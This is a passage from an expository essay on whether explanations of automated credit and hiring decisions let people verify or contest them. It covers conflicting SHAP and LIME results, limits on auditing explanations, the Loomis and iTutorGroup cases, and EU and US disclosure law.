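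Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a linear model adds 0.05 to the score for each $1,000 of debt, and the applicant's debts are exactly average. The gradient for debt is 0.05, possibly the largest of any input. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models multiplies 0.05 by the difference between her debts and the average, so the SHAP value is zero. Both numbers are correct, since the gradient shows that more debt would raise her score, while the SHAP value shows that her debts don't set her apart from other people. Krishna and colleagues' results on the COMPAS network are consistent with this explanation. Two methods that report slopes agreed with each other, as did two that multiply slopes by the inputs' values, but the two pairs disagreed strongly.

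An applicant who receives a list headed "main reasons" won't know which of these questions it answers. The professionals also struggled when explanations conflicted. In a second study, 14 practitioners said they met such conflicts in their daily work. Seven settled them with personal rules of thumb, such as preferring a favourite or more recent method, and five had no way to settle them. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

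*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, with developers controlling how much they agree. But agreement is weak evidence, since SHAP values, an anchor and a counterfactual were each the same for *f* as for *g*.

### Who chooses the explanation

A developer who gets conflicting explanations can investigate them, but a loan applicant usually gets only one, chosen by the lender. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a company helping doctors to use its diagnostic software, from adversarial ones, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things. For example, a refused applicant may want grounds for a complaint, while the lender would prefer that she find none.

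Bordt and colleagues list four choices that affect the explanation she reads: the method, its settings, the exact model, and the reference population. Even standard tools leave a lot of room for choice. On a German credit data set, a common type of model gave each person more than 100 different counterfactuals. On a diabetes data set, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but produced different SHAP values for a patient for whom they made the same prediction. The lender can therefore pick a true statement that suits it. Researchers have also shown that a dishonest provider can manipulate explanations.

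Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model's output has no unique true reason, so nobody can say which of two reasonable explanations is more correct. This does not mean that every explanation is acceptable.

A SHAP value is a definite number once someone has chosen the model, the reference population and the treatment of missing inputs, and an examiner with enough access can check the arithmetic. A regulator could remove much of the lender's discretion by prescribing a method and its settings. The lender would still choose the model, though, and the prescribed method might not answer the applicant's question.

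They also point out that an examiner who can test the model directly on her own files has little need for the lender's explanations.

### Checking explanations against other people's files

Applicants can't run the model, but a consumer group could collect thousands of their files, each with its decision and explanation, and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many files the group would need.

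A local explanation can be defined as a region around an applicant's file, together with a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions there. An anchor fits this definition directly, since its region is the set of people who satisfy its conditions. Gradients and LIME fit if we treat them as linear approximations that hold near the file. SHAP doesn't fit because it has no obvious region, so results based on this definition don't cover it.

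An explanation's local loss is the share of people in its region for whom the simple rule mispredicts the model's decision. The auditor sets a threshold γ, say 10%, and tries to estimate the fraction of all explanations with a local loss at least that high. She sees only a random sample of people, with their decisions and explanations.

The difficulty depends on what Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call locality (λ), the share of the population inside the smallest region that any explanation uses. To test an explanation, the auditor needs other people from its region. If each region holds one person in 1,000, a collection of 200,000 files will contain about 200 people from each. If each holds one in 10 million, the expected number is 0.02, and she will almost certainly have nobody to compare.

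One might hope that weak evidence from many regions would add up to a reliable estimate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that in the worst case it doesn't. For any auditing procedure there are a model and a set of explanations that defeat it at least a third of the time unless the number of files is roughly in proportion to 1/λ. They also give a procedure that succeeds with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

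files, ignoring constants and logarithms, where ε₁ is the tolerated relative error in the threshold and ε₂ the tolerated error in the final estimate. With γ and ε₁ both at 0.1, the second term is 10,000/λ. So large regions make auditing possible, if not cheap.

The region that an explanation covers can become extremely small when a model has many inputs. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions, one for each input, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball-shaped region either gets at least a sixth of the people in its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With 50 inputs, that share is less than one person in 10²³.

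The nested-spheres example shows only that a simple-looking problem can force regions to be this small; real loan data doesn't have that structure. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors, which deliberately seek high coverage, can be auditable on tables with few inputs. For complex data with many inputs, they conclude that groups of users cannot verify explanations from decisions and explanations alone, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the model locally, and they could still mislead people in other ways.

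Under more favourable assumptions, explaining one decision can show whether a model uses a particular input, such as a postcode. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to find this out. Without explanations, she can test random pairs of files that differ only in the postcode. She needs about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of catching a model that decides differently on the two files in 1% of such pairs. If the model is linear and the operator truthfully supplies the closest counterfactual, she needs only one query. The shortest route to the opposite decision then changes every input that carries any weight, in proportion to that weight, so if the counterfactual leaves the postcode alone, the model ignores it.

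That is a large gain, but it depends on the operator being truthful, the model being linear and the counterfactual being the closest one. Anchors helped less reliably. In the worst case they gave the auditor no information beyond the decision itself, though in experiments typical anchors substantially reduced the number of queries.

### Finding bugs, and adding guarantees

Explanations can still be useful to people who build models. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A version trained without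 many of these accidental clues reached 69.0% on the web pages, although it had scored lower on the original test.

In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf had snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw explanations that highlighted the parts of each picture that led to the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

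These successes are compatible with the negative theorems, because a developer can treat an explanation as a lead to test. If LIME points to message headers, she can delete the headers and retrain the model, and if the lead was false she has lost an afternoon. Günther and colleagues say that explanations can be a useful heuristic for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. A refused applicant can't retrain the model to test an explanation, so a wrong one may lead them to spend a year paying down the wrong debt.

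For her, the more promising idea is to add a guarantee about the model. Suppose the lender tells her that with $8,000 less debt she would have scored 0.07 instead of 0.10, below the cut-off of 0.09. On its own, this describes only one hypothetical file. For all she knows, paying off $8,500 would lead to another refusal. Now suppose the lender also guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.004 for each $1,000 of debt. Since 0.07 is 0.02 below the cut-off, her debt would have to change by at least another $5,000 in either direction for the score to reach it. With everything else the same, any reduction of more than $3,000 and less than $13,000 would have got her the loan.

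If the lender could promise only that the score changes by no more than 0.5 for each $1,000, the safe range would shrink to $40 either side of the counterfactual. That would still count as informative under Günther and colleagues' definition, but it would be no use for planning a repayment. They studied tables of data, such as loan files, and left images, text and language models for later work.

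A guarantee of this kind constrains the whole model, so the applicant cannot confirm it from her own file. If the lender asserts it without proof, she again has to rely on the lender's word.

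## Does an explanation help a person overturn a wrong decision?

If the lender truthfully tells the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with $8,000 less debt, she could pay off that amount and apply again. Researchers call this recourse, the ability to get a better decision by changing one's circumstances. Or she could argue that the lender should not have refused her, which is a matter of contestability.

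Recourse is for an applicant who accepts that the refusal was correct, while contestability is for one who suspects it was wrong. The two also require different information. For recourse, she needs to know about things she can change, such as her debts. As *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out, the best grounds for a challenge often concern things she can't change, such as her race or age, so one counterfactual is unlikely to serve both purposes.

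### What counts as a wrong decision

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) judge a decision by the decision maker's own standards. Our lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and it refuses anyone whose default risk is above a threshold τ = 0.09. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would default and 0 if she would repay. Let *x* be her true details and *x̃* the details in the lender's file. Let *p* be the true default rate among people with given details and *p̂* the network's estimate of it.

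| Decision | Refuse her if | What the lender would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | *y* = 1 | Whether she would really default |
| Epistemically correct | *p*(*x*) > τ | The true default rate among people with her details |
| Actual | *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ | Only its own file and its own network |

A refusal can be epistemically correct but normatively wrong, which here means only that it fails the lender's own aim. If the true default rate among people with the applicant's details is 0.10, the lender's threshold requires it to refuse them all, although nine in ten would have repaid. Someone who thinks the threshold is too strict, or the model discriminatory, has an ethical complaint, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. They hold the lender to its own principles because people settle most such disputes by negotiation rather than in court.

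They then distinguish four things that an applicant might be able to show.

| Level | What she can show | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender misjudged whether she would repay | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender misjudged what her true details warrant | Incorrect feature values, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender decides wrongly about some file close to hers | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
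| Somewhere inaccuracy | The network's estimate is off for some file close to hers | LIME weights that conflict with a sound rule of thumb |

Only the first two give the lender a reason to reverse its refusal of the applicant. Almost every model makes some mistakes, so a mistake about a similar file doesn't show whether the decision about her was wrong.

### Why a strange explanation does not settle the case

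It is natural to think that an absurd explanation exposes a bad decision. Freiesleben and colleagues produced one from a German data set of 1,000 borrowers. Their model refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 and would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. (The model was a deliberately overgrown decision tree. It was right about 68% of test cases, in data where 70% of borrowers were good risks, so approving everybody would have worked slightly better.)

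The model refused an application at 1,344 but would have accepted it at 1,382. Two people whose applications differ by only 38 should surely get the same answer. If so, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. The mistake may be the acceptance, in which case the refusal was right.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 0.5, but its model mistakenly doubles the estimate for everyone whose true chance is below 0.5. An applicant with a true chance of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while an applicant with a true chance of 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. The first applicant has found a real error in the model, but correcting it would reverse the second applicant's approval and leave the first applicant's refusal in place.

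A LIME explanation gives a person even less support for overturning a decision. Suppose its weights indicate that higher income lowers an applicant's chance of a loan, although higher income should only help. If LIME fits the network closely enough, some of the network's estimates for inputs close to the applicant's must be wrong. But those estimates could all still fall on the correct side of the approval threshold, in which case the lender has made no wrong decisions.

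An anchor can conflict with a rule that people have learned from experience. For example, the anchor might show that the model refuses nearly everyone with a long loan and a low current account balance, while the human rule is to accept people with long loans and large savings. If enough people fit both descriptions, the model is treating some of them wrongly. If the human rule is sound and covers a particular applicant, her refusal is wrong, but the rule alone proves that, so the anchor adds nothing to her case.

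### Ten models and one applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversal. The first is predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that give different predictions for the same person. This can happen because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights. Suppose the lender trains ten networks on the same data by the same procedure, and all ten do equally well on the held-out loans. Our applicant could still be refused under six of them and approved under the other four.

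The lender uses one of the ten networks and has no reason to think it better than the rest. Four of the ten are wrong about her if the epistemically correct decision is to refuse her, and six are wrong if it is to approve her, so a network picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. In general, the minimum chance of error is the share of networks that approve or the share that refuse, whichever is smaller.

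This number bounds the chance of error before the lender picks a network, not the probability that her refusal was wrong. If refusing her was correct, the lender happened to pick one of the six networks that got it right, and she has no complaint about the result. Ten networks are also a small sample, so with a six-to-four split, the share of all such networks that would approve her could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The bound also doesn't account for errors that all the networks share, so a unanimous refusal could still be wrong.

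The reason for the disagreement matters too. The six might score her at 0.10 and the four at 0.08, which would make her a borderline case. The lender loses $10,000 on a default and earns $1,000 on a good loan, so it would expect to lose $100 on her at the higher risk and make $120 at the lower one. Reversing the decision would cost it little. Or the scores might range from 0.02 to 0.30, which would mean that the data barely determine her risk. Either way, the split seems a good reason for a person to review her file, but a weaker reason to approve her outright, since most of the networks still reject her.

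An incorrect feature value gives her a much stronger case. Suppose the lender's file includes an $8,000 car loan that she finished repaying last year, and she has the receipt. According to the lender's own counterfactual, she would have scored 0.07 with $8,000 less debt, so the lender has to approve her or admit that it doesn't trust its network. If it reruns the corrected file through all ten networks and nine approve her, most of the disagreement between them is gone too. To find such errors, she would need to see her file and try out corrected values. This argument depends on the network being right and the file wrong, whereas the argument from multiplicity depends on the reverse, so she would have to present them as alternatives.

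Overruling evidence concerns facts that the model never considered. Suppose the file is accurate, but she has a signed contract for a permanent job at twice her present salary. None of the ten networks has an input for that, so rerunning them won't help. She has to persuade a human reviewer that people with her details and such a contract default less than 9% of the time. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this with a student who answers an accusation of cheating by showing her drafts. They rely on the principle that a decision should take account of all the available evidence, and offer a proof that with ideal models, extra evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions.

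The proof works for a threshold of one half, but not for our lender's threshold. If a group has an average default risk of 0.08, the lender approves everyone, and 8% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then splits the group into equal halves with risks of 0.01 and 0.15. The lender refuses the riskier half, most of whom would have repaid, and 43% of its decisions are now wrong. Yet its expected profit per applicant rises from $120 to $445. So the lender has good reason to want more evidence, but applicants as a group can't assume it will lead to fewer mistaken refusals.

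This would demand a lot of lenders, who would have to train several models, open them to queries and read what applicants submit. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a lender unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. They do not say who would supply the evidence if the lender is unwilling.

### What happened in 168 legal cases

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) looked for the same gap in legal disputes. He argues that a challenge can fail at five points and that most work on accountability deals only with the first.

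| Failure | What it would mean for the applicant |
|---|---|
| Opacity | The lender gives no reason |
| Explanation without evidence | It cites her debts, but she can't check the figure or test its effect |
| Evidence without a forum | She can prove a mistake, but nobody will hear her |
| A forum without standards | Someone hears her, but may decide however they like |
| Standards without remedies | She wins, and the lender changes nothing |

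Stewart collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people had challenged an algorithmic decision through courts, regulators or other formal channels. The cases covered employment, housing, credit and insurance, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. He coded access to evidence as full if the challengers obtained the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. He coded it as partial if they saw outputs or could infer patterns from aggregate data, and as none if the system stayed opaque throughout. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding against the organisation or a settlement of at least $50,000.

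| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 with some access and 1 of 11 without. The one success without access came when California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry. All six failures with full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to American law shielding platforms from liability.

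He also graded the explanations organisations gave. Among cases with access to evidence, 94% succeeded where the explanation was detailed, 92% where it was partial and 94% where there was none. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

Stewart says these figures do not establish a causal effect and almost certainly reflect selection. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, people drop cases when the evidence disappoints them, and challengers with a strong case may be more likely both to get access and to win. Government agencies had access in every resolved case they brought, so the comparison is partly between agencies and people with few resources. Stewart coded all the cases himself, and nobody else checked his coding. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, his coding of access matched in 94% of them. His rule for borderline cases is also a problem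 because he counted access as partial if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, which is itself a sign of a good case.

The counts also differ slightly, since Stewart's case list contains 14 resolved cases without access rather than 11. Three of the extra failures, involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, appear in his discussion as cases with access. Lack of evidence is not an obvious reason for some of the other failures on the list. Arbitration clauses ended three claims against Uber and Lyft, and the Federal Trade Commission took no action on two complaints.

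The contrast is too large for these corrections to remove, but it supports only a fairly modest conclusion. Challengers who win nearly always have some evidence about how the system behaves, and a good explanation has not been an obvious substitute for that evidence.

### Loomis and iTutorGroup

Stewart illustrates the contrast with two cases. In the first, Eric Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had calculated his risk scores. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin answered in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that he could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the report. That would let him catch an error in the number of arrests, but not a flaw in how COMPAS weighted them.

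Loomis contended that COMPAS treated gender as a risk factor, while the state said that it assessed everyone alike and then compared each person with others of the same gender. Rerunning COMPAS with Loomis's gender changed to "female" might have settled this. If being male counted against him, his score should have fallen. On the state's account, it would probably have risen, since women reoffend less and the same history would stand out more among them.

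It is less clear that evidence would have changed his sentence. The sentencing judge later said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin found that he had given the scores little or no weight. The court did limit future use of the scores: judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and reports must carry warnings, including that the company keeps its weighting secret and that some studies question whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't help a defendant show that his own score is wrong.

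In the second case, iTutorGroup's software rejected a woman over 55 who had applied to teach English online. According to HR Dive, the complaint says that she applied again about a day later, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued, alleging that the company had programmed the software to reject older applicants, with a lower age limit for women than for men. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000.

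Stewart codes this case as full access and says that patterns in the company's aggregated outputs revealed the discrimination. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* suggests otherwise, because the parties had planned to leave evidence about the rejected applicants to a second phase and settled before reaching it. The known evidence that started the case came from one person's experiment. She didn't need an explanation of the software, but she did need to run it twice, which required giving a false date of birth.

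Even this success did not overturn the original decisions. The company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, and the settlement averaged less than $1,825 for each of the more than 200 rejected applicants.

### A right to query the system

Stewart proposes a right of "counterfactual interrogation" that would make such experiments legitimate. Anyone who received an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part could ask within 30 days to test the algorithm. They would get up to 50 queries on the version of the model that had assessed them. For each altered application they would see the score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank, but not the model's internals. The important difference from an ordinary counterfactual explanation is that the person, rather than the organisation, would choose what to change.

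Any of four results would give her grounds for appeal:

- A change that should be irrelevant turns a refusal into an approval, or the reverse.
- It moves her rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves her rank by more than 5 points when she is within 10 points of the threshold.
- At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

Regulators would list the changes that should be irrelevant in each field, such as a change in the format of an address. Stewart says the numbers can be adjusted. He estimates that a 10-point limit would flag about 40% of changes and a 20-point limit about 8%. He admits that his figures for ordinary random variation come from informal testing.

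In his worked example, a hiring system gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. When she instead changes her name to "Michael Gordon", it rises from 0.42 to 0.58. The employer must then justify the differences.

The reasoning of Freiesleben and colleagues applies here too. If graduation year should make no difference, at least one of the two scores is wrong, but it could be the 0.71. The employer might also say that the later date removes twenty years of experience. Stewart allows for this, since a large difference would lead to a review, not an automatic reversal. A harder problem is that an organisation could make its system behave well during tests and differently in real use, as carmakers have done with emissions. Stewart proposes unannounced audits and penalties,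 so the right would depend on a regulator that can catch this cheating.

### How far a counterfactual can go

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* takes a more favorable view of explanations, largely because it requires less of them. It calls a decision contestable if the person has enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence is not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, a single counterfactual can be enough. If an applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else the same, she can demand that the employer reconsider. It does not matter whether race was the main reason for the rejection, or the smallest change that would have reversed it, as long as the employer is not allowed to use race and the result is robust.

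This is consistent with Freiesleben and colleagues, who ask what should reverse a decision and leave discrimination aside. An employer that used race has broken a rule even if its prediction was accurate, so the applicant doesn't have to show which of the two decisions was mistaken.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* argues that counterfactuals help much less outside such clear cases. In one example, a hospital's model rates a vegan at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that it would have rated him at low risk if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much of it. The counterfactual helps him argue that the usual pattern doesn't apply to him, provided he knows these facts. If a mortgage file contains a wrong figure, a counterfactual would reveal it only by luck, and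 the bank would do better to show the applicant her record.

The paper also favours letting people choose their own queries, but a limited number may be too few to rule out discrimination. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were changed. She therefore has to test combinations of changes as well as single ones. Five yes-or-no characteristics can be changed, singly or together, in 31 ways, which fit within Stewart's 50 queries, but six can be changed in 63. Allowing more queries makes it easier to copy the model or extract private data from it.

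People may also not know what to ask. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skilled service jobs because of his personality test results. His complaint would have needed a counterfactual about the test, but he also had to show that his illness explained the result and had no bearing on the work. He knew about his illness and had good reports from earlier jobs, but he might not have thought to connect either with the test. The paper therefore recommends case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge, and accepts that they would be expensive.

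## What do European and American laws require?

Stewart's right to query a model is only a proposal, but the European Union already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the right covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract.

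### A contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her creditworthiness too low. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that its methods were a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had sent her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

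Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK in October 2019. The ruling became final, but the agency told her nothing more, and Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce it because they thought the agency had already complied. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to help decide exactly what the agency must hand over. The expert's list of required disclosures included CK's data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

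The information the agency had sent CK suggested very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal had rated her unfit to pay €10 a month. This discrepancy gave the Vienna court reason to ask the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can check that it is accurate. The court reasoned that if people couldn't verify what a company told them, any company could give them incorrect information and the right would be useless.

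### What the Court of Justice decided

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that this gives them a right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result in their own case. It relied on Article 22, which allows significant decisions by purely automated means only in certain circumstances, such as when a contract requires them or the person consents. In those two cases, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court reasoned that these rights can't fully serve their purpose unless people first understand the reasons for the decision.

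The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can tell which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. Our lender might satisfy this by telling the applicant that she would have got the loan with $8,000 less debt.

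The Court did not adopt the Vienna court's test for verification and instead pointed CK to other rights. The opening words of Article 15 give her access to her personal data so that she can check whether they are correct. If the agency had used a different profile from the one it sent her, she could get that profile too, and the agency would have to explain why the two results differed.

If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this.

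The ruling leaves most of the verification to regulators and courts. If the agency explains a procedure that it did not apply, it breaks the law, but CK may be unable to tell this from the explanation. A regulator can find out, because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs. The Court requires disclosure to regulators so that they can decide what the person may see, but it did not order them to test explanations against models. CK's dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year, and by the time the Court ruled, she had waited more than five years since her victory in 2019.

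### The dispute before the ruling

The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi therefore argued that no such right existed. On their reading, companies owed people a general description of the system, which they could write before making any decisions. Selbst and Powles replied that year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues still considered the question unsettled and expected the Court of Justice to resolve it.

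National courts had mostly taken a narrow view. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the weights that applied across all cases. In 2025 the Court of Justice reasoned much as Selbst and Powles had. It also compared translations of "meaningful", which are closer to "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "significant" in Spanish, and decided that the information should be all three.

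An earlier ruling, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, had closed another gap. Article 22 applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". A credit agency could say it only calculates scores and leaves decisions to the bank, while the bank could say its staff decide and it doesn't know how the agency calculates them. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, CK would have had a much weaker claim against Dun & Bradstreet, since the phone operator had refused her. A lender whose staff genuinely weigh a score against other evidence may still fall outside Article 22.

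### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of such a system, even if they are not fully automated. A person significantly affected by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right.

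Articles 10 to 12 concern how the developer built the system:

- Article 10 covers data governance. The developer must keep track of where its data came from, how people labelled them and what assumptions it made, and must examine them for bias.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Among other things, it must state what the system is designed to optimise for.
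- Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, sort these duties by what the explanation covers and when it is due. Article 86 requires an explanation of one output after the decision, while Article 11 requires technical documentation of the whole system before anyone uses it. They infer that an Article 86 explanation should be short and may leave things out, but that the technical documentation has to be detailed.

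The documentation goes to the authorities, so our applicant would not see how the lender had defined its label. A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as one that enforces discrimination law, might help her. Under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), such bodies can get the documentation from the authority that supervises the market if they need it for their work.

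The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 10 to 12 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The regulation did not amend Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation therefore formally applies 16 months before the Act's documentation rules apply to lenders.

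That right may have little effect until the other rules start, because the postponed provisions include the ones that define which systems are high-risk. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that are already in use when those provisions start, unless the systems later undergo significant design changes. Read literally, the exemption covers Article 86 as well as Articles 10 to 12. Our lender could start using its network in November 2027 and stay exempt for years, especially if retraining it on newer loans doesn't count as a significant design change. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were already in use.

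### The Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives refused borrowers in the EU a more practical way to challenge the decision. If a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, get a clear explanation of the assessment, give their point of view and ask the lender to review the refusal. The explanation includes the logic and risks of the processing and how it affected the decision.

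Górski points out that "involves" is a much easier condition to meet than the GDPR's "solely". He concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, because the directive already provides the right. That seems slightly too broad. Article 86 is displaced only where another law provides the same right, so it could still help a self-employed person who wants a business loan, which is not consumer credit.

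The directive also requires the lender to base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and to use only what is necessary and proportionate. A regulator could check this requirement using the network's list of inputs.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't just say she failed to reach the qualifying score. This duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so in that respect it is broader than the GDPR.

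The lender's reasons can give little detail. The official commentary on Regulation B says that listing more than four is unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

The commentary also leaves the lender to choose a method for selecting the reasons, and gives two acceptable examples. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose a simple scoring system produces these figures:

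| Factor | Her points | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 20 | 28 | 35 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 | 22 | 20 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she is 12 points short on account age and 8 short on debts, so account age is the main reason. But compared with all applicants, she is 10 points short on account age and 15 short on debts, so debts are the main reason. If a model has 50 inputs and the lender lists only about four reasons, the choice of comparison group could determine whether she is told about her debts at all. The lender makes this choice, much as it chooses the reference population in SHAP.

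The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, had tried to apply these rules strictly to machine learning. In a circular of May 2022, it said that lenders could not use a model's complexity to excuse failing to give specific reasons. In a second circular, in September 2023, it said that they could not pick the nearest reason from the sample form if it was not the real one. The Bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. But applicants can no longer cite the Bureau's view that complexity is no defence. In Europe, the Court of Justice has made that principle binding law.

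Regulation B contains less about how lenders build their models, and its main requirement applies to scoring systems that use an applicant's age. The lender must derive such a system from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. A lender that trained its network on loan officers' opinions would arguably fail the first condition, but the condition would not apply if the network did not use age.

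Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and other important matters. It would have required organisations to assess the impact of their systems and give reasons for adverse decisions. The state delayed that law, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which is due to take effect in January 2027. The new law keeps the duty to explain adverse decisions but drops the compulsory impact assessments.

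### Two kinds of duty

| Law | Explaining an output | Showing how a system was built |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Impact assessments, and information for regulators on demand |
| EU AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | Data governance, documentation and logging (Articles 10 to 12), from December 2027 or August 2028 |
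| Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation of the credit assessment, from November 2026 | Limits on the information a lender may use |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Specific principal reasons | Statistical standards for scoring systems that use age |
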